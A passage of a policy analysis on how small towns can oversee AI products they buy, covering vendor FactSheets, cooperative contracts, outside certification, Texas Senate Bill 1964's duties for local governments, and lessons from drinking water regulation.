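Vendor checklists often require the expertise that they are supposed to replace. The *AI Vendor Assessment Plan*, a form from Virginia's Office of Data Governance and Analytics, lists documents a vendor might supply, with two columns of boxes beside them. The buyer uses the first column to mark whether the vendor provided each document and the second to mark whether it is adequate for the state's use. A clerk can fill in the first column for any product, but the second requires somebody who knows what an adequate validation method looks like.

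The coalition replies that volunteers can gain the skills through its committees and training. That may be enough to recognize an evasive answer, but few clerk-treasurers will find time to learn what mean average precision is.

In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert and colleagues recommend treating a FactSheet as the start of a conversation with the vendor. A privacy specialist in a city of more than 750,000 people told them that one vendor had answered as well as it could because it "felt safe in the relationship with us". This is good advice for a large city, but a town with 1,200 water accounts may never get to talk to anyone at the vendor except sales staff.

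San José limits the work by sorting purchases according to risk. Its Digital Privacy Office approves low-risk systems quickly. For high-risk systems, it requires a FactSheet and an impact assessment, and staff then review the answers, test the system and monitor it. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026), an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, recommends the same approach to states and notes that San José runs the office with existing staff and no dedicated budget line. A town of 3,000 has no existing staff to use, but sorting by risk could still help its manager decide to spend her limited time on the billing software instead of the chatbot that drafts newsletters.

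It would be better for different people to fill in Virginia's two columns. The town would fill in the first and treat a blank as a reason to refuse. Another template from the Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics already tells buyers that a vendor's failure to provide technical details "is a red flag". A reviewer at the coalition or the state would fill in the second column once for each product and publish the result. A large city's finished review would help small towns much more than another blank template.

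The registry covers few products so far. The coalition counted more than 50 FactSheets in August 2025, so a clerk will probably not find her billing vendor there.

### Copying another buyer's contract

The GovAI Coalition also wrote a vendor agreement, a set of standard terms that a government can add to its contract, because a FactSheet alone does not oblige the vendor to do anything after the sale. Its planning slides listed 11 headings for the agreement, including incident response, ongoing monitoring and auditing. The aim was to give agencies "more teeth on AI-specific issues".

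Terms like these would have helped the town in the water billing example. An incident clause might require the vendor to tell every customer when one of them finds a fault, so no manager would have to spot the pattern alone. A monitoring clause could require the vendor to report its error rate every quarter. A right to audit is less useful to a town without an auditor, unless the contract lets the town send someone else, such as the state.

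A vendor has to agree to a contract's terms. California can require suppliers to "track and disclose the quality of the GenAI Training Data", as it does in the California Department of General Services' *GenAI Special Provisions*, but a small town that asked for the same clause might lose the deal.

In San Antonio, a city of about 1.5 million people, Emily Royall led a team that tested AI products in nearly 30 pilot projects and then wrote requirements into the city's purchases. Even in a city that large, the team "quickly realized we lacked market leverage", Royall writes in *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* (2025).

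Royall proposes cooperative purchasing, with performance standards written into the shared contract. Vendors that met the standards would gain access to many governments at once, a stronger incentive than any single government could offer. Royall now co-chairs the coalition's procurement committee, so he has a stake in the idea, but the arithmetic supports it. Buying together, 300 towns with 1,200 water accounts each would represent 360,000 accounts, as many as a big city.

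One state usually negotiates such a contract for the rest, often through NASPO ValuePoint, the purchasing program of the state procurement officials' association. The program accounted for more than four in five of the state AI contracts in a 2023 collection by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, according to Kim and Kesari. A town that joins one of these contracts inherits the lead state's vetting, including any gaps in it.

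To see how common the gaps are, Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from Utah, California and Florida:

| Type of provision | Share |
|---|---|
| Standard boilerplate | 77% |
| Transparency, such as audit rights and reporting | 5.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 3.0% |
| Fairness and accountability, such as bias testing | 2.4% |

The last row amounts to about 90 provisions across 215 contracts, so more than half of the contracts had no fairness or accountability provision. The share of provisions is a crude measure, because one strong audit clause can matter more than five vague ones and long contracts are full of boilerplate. But the finding that many contracts lack these terms does not depend on how strong the clauses are. The article's introduction also wrongly describes the sample as "thousands" of contracts.

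From 2013 to 2015, Michigan wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of unemployment fraud using a detection system it had bought. Kim and Kesari report that the contract had no meaningful provision for an independent performance audit, which might have caught the system's 93% false-positive rate. If it had been a joint contract, other states could have bought the same system with the same gap in oversight.

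Omissions also last a long time, because the average AI contract in the 2023 collection ran for seven years. A vendor that updates its model every year, like the one in the sample FactSheet, could do so about six times before anyone renegotiated the terms. Kim and Kesari want states to require an up-to-date fact sheet before awarding or renewing a contract, on the principle of "no test, no renewal". If a lead state did this, every town on its contract would benefit without negotiating.

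The coalition's AI Contract Hub, which it runs with the company Pavilion, has made contracts easier to find and listed more than 50 of them in August 2025. A clerk who finds one there should ask the government that originally signed it what its staff tested. If they only compared prices, using the contract saves the town some paperwork but adds no evidence about the product.

### Approval by an outside tester

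Towns already buy many products they cannot test themselves. Town managers don't have to analyze water treatment chemicals, for example, because accredited laboratories test them against published standards. Royall wrote in September 2025 that AI had no comparable system of independent labs and certification.

Cloud security has a shared vetting program called GovRAMP, a nonprofit modeled on the federal government's FedRAMP. An independent assessor checks a cloud product against a fixed list of security controls. GovRAMP then publishes the product's status and keeps monitoring the product. Any government can rely on the result, so a town can benefit from an expert review by looking up the product. The vendor pays for the assessment and can pass the cost on to its customers.

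Georgia adopted GovRAMP in September 2026 as its primary framework for approving and monitoring outside cloud services, according to GL Solutions' *Georgia Adopts GovRAMP for State Cloud Security*. Since October 1, new state contracts that include cloud services have had to align with the framework's requirements. The requirements apply to the state's own purchases, but a town that buys the same product gets a vendor that has already met them.

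Some approvals now cover AI products, but they mostly assess security and management, and none checks whether output such as a water bill is correct. FedRAMP is prioritizing chatbots for federal workers if they meet criteria such as secure login, separation of customer data and demand from at least five large agencies. Companies can also get certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organization manages its AI. Bologa, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis, describes ISO certification as a globally recognized commercial credential but warns that small vendors may struggle to pay for the consultants and auditors.

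Accuracy is harder to certify than security because it depends much more on where people use the product. Royall's team found that classification programs trained on closed campuses in the Midwest often failed on the streets of San Antonio. Likewise, an approval of Flock's cameras would not have covered how high Roseville mounted them.

This is a serious objection to publishing only a pass or fail result, but a tester could publish more detail. For the water billing feature, a laboratory could run the software on old meter readings from a suburb, a farming town and a lake resort, and report the error rate for each. The manager of the town full of summer cabins would read the resort figure. She would still need the crew to check some meters by hand, since her cabins may differ from those in the test, but she would know roughly what error rate to expect and could complain if she found a higher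 one.

The coalition has discussed its own certification, a "GovAI Stamp of Approval". Kuehnert and colleagues asked government employees what a vendor should have to do to earn it. One version would award badges based on the quality of the vendor's FactSheet, which would reward companies that write well about their products. The researchers advise the coalition not to base a certification on FactSheets alone, and to also help governments share their experiences with products they have bought. That would be cheap, and even a small town could contribute, because a clerk who has used the software for a year knows things that the vendor left off its FactSheet.

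Certification that involved real testing would need qualified testers, who are scarce. Singapore is setting up a program to certify testing firms because businesses have no clear definition of a qualified one, according to Singapore EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems*. American towns would benefit from a similar program only after someone had settled what the testers should measure, which nobody has done for most government uses of AI.

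### When a vendor supplies the oversight tool

Georgia has also bought software to oversee its AI, through a deal with the startup Darwin AI that the state announced in June 2026 (Rueter, 2026, *Georgia Will Build Statewide AI ‘Guardrails’ With Darwin*). The product, Darwin Govern, is meant to show the Georgia Technology Authority and state agencies where they are using AI, and to give them one place to manage policies, records and compliance. This could help them track what AI they use, which even well-staffed cities do badly. It is unclear whether the tool would detect an AI feature that runs on a billing company's servers.

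The arrangement has a conflict of interest. Once the guardrails are in place, agencies will be able to build AI workflows with LaunchPad, another Darwin product, according to the announcement carried in SalesTechStar's *Georgia Lays the Foundation for Responsible AI in State Government*. Darwin would then be selling AI to the state while helping the state monitor it, and could lose sales if its monitoring tool flagged too many problems.

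Darwin Govern may still be a good product, and a state with technical staff can check it. Georgia's own employees could list the AI systems in a few agencies by hand, including any built with LaunchPad, and count how many the tool missed. The test would not require access to Darwin's code, and the state could publish the results for other buyers.

Towns may need those results. The Georgia announcement concerns state agencies, but Darwin AI also sells its platform through NASPO ValuePoint and several other cooperative contracts that local governments can use. The platform has Texas's TX-RAMP Level 2 security certification, according to a sponsored article in Industry Insider. A clerk could reasonably take the certification as evidence that the platform will keep the town's data safe. To find out whether it detects the AI feature in her billing software, she could ask Darwin to show her that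 feature on the dashboard before the town subscribes.

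## The Texas law on government AI and the duties it puts on every local government

The GovAI Coalition's templates are voluntary, but Texas has required some oversight of AI since September 1, 2025, when Senate Bill 1964 took effect. The law imposes a uniform obligation, a legal duty that does not vary with a government's size or staff, so Houston and a town of 3,000 have the same duties.

The Senate passed the bill 31–0 and the House passed it 104–6. In a statement printed in the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis, S.B. 1964* (2025), the sponsor promised that new AI would be "vetted for fairness, transparency, and security before being implemented". The law leaves nearly all of that vetting to the town when a town buys the AI.

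### The systems that get the most scrutiny

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964* defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from the information it receives how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The strictest duties apply to a narrower category, the heightened scrutiny AI system. This is a system "specifically intended" to make a consequential decision on its own, or to be a controlling factor in one. The definition depends on three other terms:

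- A consequential decision has a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a person gets access to a government service, or on what conditions.
- A controlling factor is either the principal basis for a consequential decision or something capable of altering its outcome.
- An output is the principal basis for a decision when a government uses it without human review or without meaningful consideration by a human.

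A system can stay in the category even when a person is involved in the decision. For example, a town might offer cheaper water to low-income households and buy software that scores the applications. If the software rejects people and nobody looks at the results, its output is the principal basis for the decision. If a clerk reads every application with the score beside it, the score is still a controlling factor because it could change her mind.

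The definitions are circular if read literally. The law defines a "principal basis" as an output from a heightened scrutiny system, but a system can fall into that category because its output is a principal basis. A town can avoid the problem by asking only whether the output could alter the outcome, since an output that nobody reviews could certainly do so.

The law excludes systems intended to perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, do a preparatory task for an assessment, or detect patterns in past decisions. The exclusion for preparatory tasks could remove much of the category, because a vendor can describe almost any score that can alter a decision as preparation for one.

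It is also unclear whose intention counts. A vendor may sell a scoring tool as "decision support" to a town that approves whatever the tool recommends. The City of Arlington's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), written for a city of about 400,000, copies the state's definition but classifies a system by whether its output is in fact a controlling factor in a consequential decision. That test is better for a town too, because the clerk knows how her office uses the tool but can only guess what its maker intended.

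### Local duties and state duties

The law gives local governments four main duties. They must adopt a code of ethics and a set of minimum standards, both written by the state's Department of Information Resources. They must review how they deploy and use heightened scrutiny systems, and give that review to the department if it asks. They must also post a standardized notice about certain AI systems. State agencies have to do more:

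| Duty | State agencies | Local governments |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the code of ethics and minimum standards | Yes | Yes |
| Post the standardized notice | Yes | Yes |
| Review heightened scrutiny systems | Yes, in a regular review | Yes, sent to the state only on request |
| List all AI systems for the state | Yes | No |
| Tell people when they are dealing with AI | Yes, unless it is obvious | Not under this law |
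| Assess the risk of unlawful harm | Yes, or the vendor does | No |
| Report known violations | Yes | No |

In the law, "unlawful harm" means only illegal harm to a member of a protected class, such as a racial group, through a consequential decision. A billing system that overcharged households at random would not cause unlawful harm in this sense, even if the overcharges were large.

The words "on request" were added late. The Senate's version required local governments to give their reviews to the department without being asked, according to the House Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency's *Bill Analysis, C.S.S.B. 1964*. The change saves every town a filing, but it also means the department does not automatically learn which towns use which products. The department would need that information to judge a vendor's evidence once for all of its customers.

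The duty to review may also be hard to enforce. The attorney general can go to court to stop violations of the new subchapter on AI, but that duty is in a different part of the Government Code. The Senate's version would have let the attorney general act on complaints about violations of the state's information resources provisions generally, but the House narrowed this to the AI provisions. So the attorney general may have no power under the law to act against a town that never does a review, unless the department's standards separately require one.

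The law makes a state agency's impact assessment confidential but does not extend that protection to a local government's review. Unless another exemption applies, residents may be able to get the review through the state's public records law, much as researchers obtained the search logs from license plate readers.

### The code and the minimum standards

The department writes one code of ethics and one set of minimum standards for both state and local bodies. The code and the standards must follow the AI Risk Management Framework, a federal guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

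The code covers all AI systems. The department published a proposed version on November 7, 2025, with seven principles: human oversight, fairness, accuracy, redress, transparency, privacy and security. The proposal would have required governments to let people challenge decisions, to document how each system met the principles and to be able to deactivate a system that caused harm, according to GovTech's *DIR Proposes Statewide AI Code of Ethics for Government Use*.

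The minimum standards cover only heightened scrutiny systems. Under the statute, they must require a government to assess and document a system's known security risks, performance metrics and transparency measures before deploying it, and again after any material change to the system, its data or its intended use. An update that added an AI feature would therefore require a new assessment, but the town would know to do one only if it noticed the update.

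GovTech's *DIR Advances Statewide Artificial Intelligence Governance Work* reports that the department's board adopted the code and the standards in February 2026. The department expected state agencies to have their own ethics policies by August. The statute requires local governments to adopt both documents but sets no deadline. It also does not specify when the first local review is due, how often to repeat it, or what it must contain.

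A town council could adopt both documents in one vote, with no technical knowledge and at almost no cost. Following the standards is harder. Arlington's policy, for example, requires the city to record how accurate each system's outputs are, how often the system fails, how its algorithms work and what data the developer trained it on. The city manager then approves or rejects the system in writing. Arlington's chief information security officer serves as the city's AI Risk Officer and checks the system before anyone signs a contract.

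In a town of 3,000, the manager would fill in, review and approve the assessment herself. She would depend on the vendor for most of the answers, which many vendors leave out even when they fill in the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet.

The statute also sets no minimum level of accuracy. Governments must document a system's performance, but a town could record that a product is wrong a third of the time and then switch it on. A minimum would be hard to write into a law that covers everything from chatbots to benefit decisions. Without one, though, the manager still has to decide what is good enough, which is the part of the job she is least able to do.

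### Nothing varies with a town's size

The law's duties for local governments do not vary with population, budget or staff. The only allowance for size applies to state agencies with 150 or fewer full-time employees, which may give the job of data management officer to an existing employee or share an officer with other agencies. Towns do not need such an officer, so the allowance would be of little use to them, but it shows that legislators had considered small agencies. The law also reserves a seat on the eight-member advisory board for a small agency, but none for local governments.

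A separate law, House Bill 3512, requires yearly AI awareness training. County Progress explains that it applies to local officials and employees, including part-timers, who have access to the government's computer systems and use a computer for at least a quarter of their duties. The requirement therefore depends on a person's job rather than the size of the town. The clerk has to take the course, while a public works employee who reads meters by hand probably does not.

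A local government that does not comply with the training duty is also ineligible for certain state criminal justice grants. It must report its compliance by August 31 each year. A small police department that depends on these grants therefore has a much stronger reason to finish the training than to finish the review of its AI.

### Who pays and who helps

The Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (2025) estimated the cost to the state at $7.28 million over two years. For local governments, it predicted only that there "could be an indeterminate fiscal impact", so legislators voted on a duty for every town in Texas without an estimate of the cost to any of them.

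The cost probably depends on whether a town has a heightened scrutiny system. Suppose it has none, and the clerk spends 20 hours in the first year adopting the documents, posting notices and writing a short review that lists no such systems. At $40 an hour, that comes to $800. If the town has one and borrows a specialist who costs $130,000 a year, two weeks of work assessing that single product would cost $5,000, or nearly 1% of what the median government serving fewer than 5,000 people spends on operations.

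The state's own estimate included ten new employees:

| Work | Employees |
|---|---|
| The code, the standards, teaching materials and forums | 6 |
| The testing program, or "sandbox" | 3 |
| Complaints | 1 |

None of the ten had the job of judging vendors' evidence for towns. The closest thing is the sandbox, where vendors give governments access to AI systems for testing before deployment, with some regulations relaxed. The estimate included $4 million over two years for the sandbox's technology, including model testing, which was more than half of the total. Participants must report performance measures to the department every quarter. If the department published those results by product, a clerk could look up tests of software she was thinking of buying, but the law requires only a summary report on participation, outcomes and recommendations.

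The department published a free training course in April 2026 and shares its own policy on acceptable AI use as a template for towns. Its AI user group has more than 1,000 members. Other organizations have also produced training, such as *Artificial Intelligence Awareness Training* from TMLIRP, a municipal risk pool. These materials can help a clerk learn what AI is or how to write a policy, but she cannot learn from such courses whether a vendor's figure of 95% holds for her town.

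The department led the response to the 2019 ransomware attack, but its statewide cybersecurity staff have since moved to a separate agency, Texas Cyber Command. A town with a security problem in an AI product may now have to deal with both agencies.

### What the vendor owes the town

The law gives a town very little power over its AI vendors. A vendor that works for a state agency may have to assess a heightened scrutiny system for risks of unlawful harm. If the vendor violates the law and fails to fix the problem after two notices, the agency can void the contract. A vendor with more than one voided contract can lose the right to sell to state agencies. None of these provisions gives a town the right to void its own contract.

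The law does not require a vendor to tell a town about a new AI feature, answer its questions or hand over test results. The department's standards must include guidelines for putting risk management duties into vendor contracts. Arlington has done this, and its policy requires vendors to follow the state code and, for heightened scrutiny systems, the federal framework. A small town can ask for the same clauses but may not get them.

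The law would serve small towns better if it required every company selling AI to a Texas government to announce new AI features and report error rates. Towns would then not need leverage over vendors to get this information, though they would still need help interpreting the error rates.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, puts more of the work on the vendor. The vendor of a high-risk system must test it and provide instructions that state its accuracy. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must follow those instructions, monitor its operation and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. It does not exempt small municipalities, but it lets them rely in similar cases on an assessment someone else has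 already done.

The European approach gives a small town better information to start from, but it has the same weakness as the Texas law. A town with no technical staff may have nobody competent to put in charge.

### One town and three systems

A Texas town of 3,000 has a license plate reader, a chatbot on its website and the water billing software with the AI feature that estimates missing meter readings. This is how the law would probably apply:

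| System | Heightened scrutiny? | State notice? | Evidence the town could give |
|---|---|---|---|
| License plate reader | Probably not | Probably not | Search logs, sharing settings, a tally of false alerts |
| Chatbot that answers questions | No | Yes | Its answers to a list of test questions |
| Billing feature | Unclear | Probably | Meters read by hand, refunds, the vendor's answers |

The plate reader can do the most harm of the three, because a misread plate can lead to a stop at gunpoint, as one did in Sherwood, Arkansas. But the device is probably outside the strictest category, because a consequential decision has to affect access to a government service, and a traffic stop does not obviously do that. The code of ethics still covers the device.

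Legislators seem to have had products other than the camera in mind, because residents do not use the camera and the law requires the notice on related applications, websites and public computer systems. But the law does not define "public-facing", so a lawyer could argue that the term covers the camera and that it needs a notice.

The chatbot is the easiest system to classify. Residents use it directly, so the town must post the notice. A chatbot that only answers questions does not make decisions about anybody's services, but one that approved or refused permit applications would. A separate provision in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* requires a "governmental agency" to tell consumers that they are interacting with AI, even when that is obvious. Arlington's policy treats that provision as binding on the city. A town could avoid the question of whether the provision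 applies to it by putting one plain sentence above the chat window telling residents that they are using AI.

The manager can also test the chatbot without any help. She could ask it 30 questions she knows the answers to, such as when the office opens or what a fence permit costs. A chatbot that gets one question in ten wrong has only about a 4% chance of answering all 30 correctly.

The billing feature is the hardest case. The town's water supply is a government service, and the price is arguably a condition of access to it. When the software sends out an estimated bill that nobody has read, the estimate is the basis for the charge. But the vendor can call filling in a missing number a narrow procedural task, and a bill that is 10% too high might not be "material", though a bill for 6,000 gallons at an empty house probably is. The case for heightened scrutiny would be much stronger if the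 software also shut off water to households that did not pay.

The town may need to post a notice about the billing feature even if it decides the feature is exempt from heightened scrutiny. The notice requirement applies to any AI system that is a controlling factor in a consequential decision. The four exclusions and the words "specifically intended" appear only in the definition of a heightened scrutiny system, so a careful town would post the notice either way.

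That notice could help with the fourth oversight task, checking the system in operation. A household that knows its bill was estimated by software has a reason to check the meter. The form covers what the system does, the data it uses and how the government complies with privacy laws and ethics standards. It would be more useful if it also included instructions for residents to report an error.

The town itself initially decides how to classify all three systems. The statute does not create an office to rule on hard cases, and the manager has an incentive to choose the easier classification. The review can be a single line if she calls the billing feature a procedural task, but a heightened scrutiny system requires a documented assessment based on information that only the vendor has. She might honestly conclude that the feature is procedural, but nobody would check unless the department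 asked or a resident complained.

In December 2025, the attorney for Dripping Springs, a small city west of Austin, told the city council that the city had no heightened scrutiny AI and no plans for any, according to Dripping Springs News' *City Council adopts policies to comply with new state laws*. Several council members worried that they were not equipped to understand the subject fully, but the council adopted an AI policy to comply with state law.

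The attorney may well be right, but the newspaper's account does not mention a search of the city's existing software for AI features, which even much larger cities have missed. A draft of the policy, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Summary* (2025), makes an IT director responsible for managing AI tools, checking their safety and approving them. A town of 3,000 that copied it would need to assign someone to that role.

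The policy does include one rule that would work anywhere, which is that city employees may use only the AI products it explicitly allows, such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude. A clerk can check whether a product is on the list without evaluating the product. However, the list will not stop an AI feature from appearing in software the city already uses.

### What anyone can see so far

The best public figures on compliance cover training and state agencies. By early May 2026, the department had received 87 applications from AI training programs, certified 57 and rejected 21. Every state agency completed the 2026 review of its technology, which included new questions about AI. The department expected to publish a final report in the fall.

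Local governments have left much less of a record. Arlington's council and Brazos County's commissioners both adopted their AI policies on June 23, 2026. The county's policy bars AI tools from making final decisions on their own, according to GovTech's *Brazos County Adopts Artificial Intelligence Use Policy*. If employees follow it, a person will be involved whenever the county uses AI output, but output that can sway that person may still be a controlling factor in the decision.

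These are policies, and no completed local review appears to be public. GovTech's account of the department's May board meeting does not mention local reviews. The state does not collect the standardized notices, so it cannot use them to count the towns that have AI.

Complaints could eventually fill some of the gap. The law requires the attorney general to run a web page where people can report problems with AI, including harm to their "financial livelihood", and to pass every complaint to the department. These complaints could reveal a pattern that no single town would notice, but residents would have to suspect that AI had set their bills and know that the page exists.

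The attorney general's first report on these complaints was due on November 30, 2026. No complaint totals appeared to be public in early December.

The department could learn more by using a power it already has. It could ask 100 towns with fewer than 5,000 people for their reviews, then check the software that ten of those towns use. If most of the 100 had never written a review, or if the software in the ten had AI features that the reviews left out, legislators would know that the duty was not working as written.

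## Uniform, scaled or shifted duties

Texas gave Houston and a town of 3,000 the same duties. Other legislatures could give small governments lighter duties or more time to comply, move the work to vendors and the state, or tell governments not to buy AI they cannot oversee. Each option has serious supporters. Some of the best evidence for choosing among them comes from older technical rules on drinking water and government websites, which also apply to towns with no specialist on staff.

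### The same duty everywhere

The argument for a uniform obligation is that residents have the same rights whatever the size of their town. If a scoring program wrongly denies a household a discounted water rate, the household loses as much in a town of 3,000 as in Houston.

Disability groups made this kind of argument about government websites. In June 2025, the National Federation of the Blind wrote to the White House budget office that delaying or rescinding a 2024 accessibility rule would severely harm disabled people. The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) summarizes the letter and delays the rule anyway. The same dispute exists over drinking water. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Advice letter Rejecting the Use of Variances for Small Drinking Water Systems* urged the agency's head not to let small systems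 use variances, which permit weaker treatment.

The AI Now Institute's *Attach Strong Conditions to Government Procurement of AI Technology* calls for binding conditions whenever a local government uses AI, with no exception for small ones. The institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, wants those conditions to be legal grounds for rejecting or voiding a contract. A town with 1,200 water accounts could rarely win such terms alone. But if every government in a state had to demand them, a vendor could not avoid them by selling to another town there.

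Opponents reply that a town with no technical staff cannot carry out a technical duty, whatever its residents deserve. The Federation answered that the website rule already excuses a government from anything that would impose an undue financial and administrative burden. An AI law could include the same defense. Supporters can also argue that a legal duty attracts money, as the head of the German IT cooperative argued about cybersecurity. That is believable for a large cooperative, but a small town has little money to reallocate.

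### Less work or more time for small governments

The main advocate of lighter duties is the Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses and small governments when federal agencies write rules. In May 2025 it told the budget office that small governments lacked the money and technical staff to follow the website rule, and recommended exempting certain small bodies or giving them more time. The Justice Department agreed on the need for more time, citing the old legal principle that "no one is bound to do what is impossible".

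One objection to lighter duties or later deadlines is that residents of small places get weaker protection or wait longer for it. Extra time is also unlikely to solve the staffing problem, because a town without a technical employee in 2027 will probably not have one in 2028.

One reply is to scale duties to what a system does instead of to the town's population. NACo recommends sorting AI projects into low risk (internal efficiency), medium risk (tools that residents use) and high risk (allocating resources or enforcing rules). A chatbot that drafts newsletters would get a quick look, while a license plate reader would get a full review even in a town the size of Eatonville. This seems fairer than a population cutoff, because a misread plate is equally dangerous anywhere. But scaling by risk only reduces the number of difficult reviews, and doesn't make each one easier for a clerk. NACo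 acknowledges that most counties have no formal AI inventory and that counties cannot easily recruit AI specialists.

The public introduction to *Creating AI Policy or Guidelines in Your City* (2026), from the National League of Cities, which represents municipalities, lists risks to accuracy, privacy, cybersecurity, transparency and public trust. It takes no position on whether duties should depend on a city's size. Only League members can read the guidance itself.

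### Duties for vendors and states

A vendor already knows how it tested its product, and a state can review the evidence once on behalf of all its towns. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, has made a similar case for national action. Machirori's *Time to reform the procurement of AI in local government* argues that local authorities lack the power to reshape purchasing on their own and must rely on suppliers to share their standards. It calls for a national taskforce that would examine the power of dominant suppliers, develop contract templates and provide independent advisers to councils with fewer resources. An American town of 3,000 people has even less bargaining power than these councils.

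But vendors can do the work badly or overstate how well they did it. A vendor that tested its water billing feature in a suburb has little reason to look for errors in a town full of summer cabins. A state team can lose its funding, as federal cybersecurity programs did. Shifting the duty could also make the town less careful. A manager who knows that the vendor has certified the product and the state has reviewed it may see no reason to send anyone out to read meters.

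These objections are good reasons to divide the work explicitly. A law could make the vendor liable for its accuracy figures and the state responsible for judging them, while the town would still compare bills with meters. NACo already recommends something like this for accessibility. It tells counties buying new AI software to require a Voluntary Product Accessibility Template, a vendor's standardized account of how accessible its product is. A clerk can require the form, but someone else must be able to check whether it is true.

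### Buying only what a town can govern

Renée Cummings, a data ethicist at the University of Virginia, gives local officials a simpler rule: "Don't buy what you can't govern." *How AI is reshaping local government and raising ethical dilemmas*, an article from the university's School of Data Science that first appeared in ICMA's magazine, describes a hypothetical small-town council that approves a system and learns the next day that the system has denied a grandmother food assistance. Cummings wants every AI contract to provide for transparency, audits and impact assessments, among other safeguards.

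The rule applies before a contract is signed, when a government has the most power. A town can still refuse a product then, whereas several of the seven cities struggled to switch off AI features in software they already depended on. AI Now's conditions would have the same effect whenever a vendor rejected them.

Read strictly, though, the rule would keep a town from buying almost any AI, because nobody there can judge a vendor's evidence. It would rule out the chatbot that saves a Maine town manager hours of drafting, but it would not stop an AI feature that arrives in an update. Doing without AI has drawbacks too. A clerk who estimates missing meter readings by hand also makes mistakes, and the software's error rate should be compared with hers. NACo says that "AI adoption is no longer optional", which may be true of counties but does not make any particular purchase safe.

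The rule becomes more practical if it covers only high-risk systems and lets a town count borrowed expertise. There is a precedent in drinking water law, under which states must have the legal authority to ensure that a new water system shows it has the technical, managerial and financial capacity to comply, according to *Small Water Systems*, a report for Congress (Humphreys 2022). A similar rule for AI could require a town to name who will do each of the five oversight tasks before it turns on a system that affects people's services or liberty. The person named for "judging the information" could work for the state. The town would have to wait until it had someone for every task.

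### What a shared review would cost

Much of the disagreement comes down to fixed costs. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that a thorough review of one AI product, including tests, costs $20,000 no matter who buys it:

| Who pays | Cost to each government | Cost per resident |
|---|---|---|
| A town of 3,000, alone | $20,000 | $6.67 |
| A city of 300,000, alone | $20,000 | About 7 cents |
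| 20 towns of 3,000, together | $1,000 plus coordination | 33 cents plus coordination |
| 100 towns of 3,000, together | $200 plus coordination | About 7 cents plus coordination |

The town on its own pays 100 times as much per resident as the city. The $20,000 it pays for one product is nearly 4% of what the median government serving fewer than 5,000 people spends on operations in a year.

If somebody spends 100 hours at $40 an hour finding 20 towns, getting their councils to agree and hiring a reviewer, coordination adds $200 to each town's cost. The towns must also use the same product to share a review. If the 20 towns use five different billing programs, with four towns on each, they need five reviews and each town's share rises to $5,000. A state could coordinate this more easily than a group of clerks because it could find all of a product's customers at once.

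Sharing helps much more with some oversight tasks than with others:

| Task | Work done once for all towns | Work that recurs in every town |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the system is in use | Listing products that contain AI | Checking which ones the town has |
| Getting information | Questioning the vendor | Finding out how the town has set the product up |
| Judging it | Assessing the vendor's tests | Describing local conditions, such as summer cabins |
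| Checking it in operation | Designing the sample, doing the statistics | Reading the meters |
| Acting on findings | Advising towns, complaining jointly to the vendor | Refunding residents, switching the feature off |

Suppose the recurring work takes 30 hours a year, or $1,200 at the same wage. Excluding coordination costs, the first year would cost a town $21,200 alone, $2,200 in a group of 20, and $1,400 in a group of 100. Most of that last figure is local labor, so adding another 100 towns would save each one only $100. In a year when the vendor does not change the product, the town might need no new review, but somebody would still have to read the meters. A state that paid only for the review would therefore remove the largest bill but leave each town with the recurring work.

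### Fifty years of drinking water rules

The Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974 is a good test of uniform standards because most of the suppliers it covers are small. Of the nearly 50,000 community water systems, which serve the same homes all year, 91% serve 10,000 people or fewer. According to the original House report, quoted by Humphreys, the standards were meant to be "achievable by large metropolitan water systems", so Congress knew it was not basing them on what small systems could achieve.

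Small water systems violate the rules more often than large ones, but the gap in health-based violations is modest. The EPA's *Compliance Evaluation of Community Water Systems in the United States* (2024) found, using fiscal year 2021 data, that about 6.5% of systems serving 10,000 people or fewer had a health-based violation, such as too much of a contaminant, compared with about 4% of larger systems. The gap was wider for other violations, mostly missed tests and late reports. These affected 33.2% of systems serving 500 people or fewer and 16.5% of those serving more than 100,000.

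The EPA also calculated the odds of a violation after accounting for who owned a system and whether its water came from the ground or the surface. The odds are the chance of having a violation divided by the chance of having none. This table sets the odds for the smallest systems at 1:

| People served | Health-based violations | Other violations |
|---|---|---|
| 500 or fewer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 501 to 3,300 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
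| 3,301 to 10,000 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 10,001 to 100,000 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| More than 100,000 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

A system serving 3,000 people is thus much more like a village's than a city's. But size predicts little about any single system. By the EPA's measure, size, ownership and water source together explain about 2% of the variation in health-based violations and less than 1% of the variation in other violations. If a state exempted every small system, it would excuse many that had no trouble meeting the standard.

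Small water systems appear to be about as common among EPA's enforcement priorities as among all water systems. In EPA's *Providing Safe Drinking Water in America*, a compliance report for 2023, 93% of priority systems served 3,300 people or fewer. That count includes campgrounds, gas stations and other places with their own water supply, nearly all of them small. Combining it with Humphreys's figures for community systems suggests that systems of this size make up roughly 93% of all water systems.

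Congress created a special variance for small water systems in 1996, but no system can use it. The variance would let a system use a cheaper treatment that protects public health but removes less of a contaminant than the standard requires. A state can grant one only if the EPA has first found that no affordable treatment would let small systems meet the standard. To judge affordability, the EPA compares a household's total cost of drinking water with 2.5% of median household income, or about $1,100 a year according to the agency's *Small Drinking Water System Variances*.

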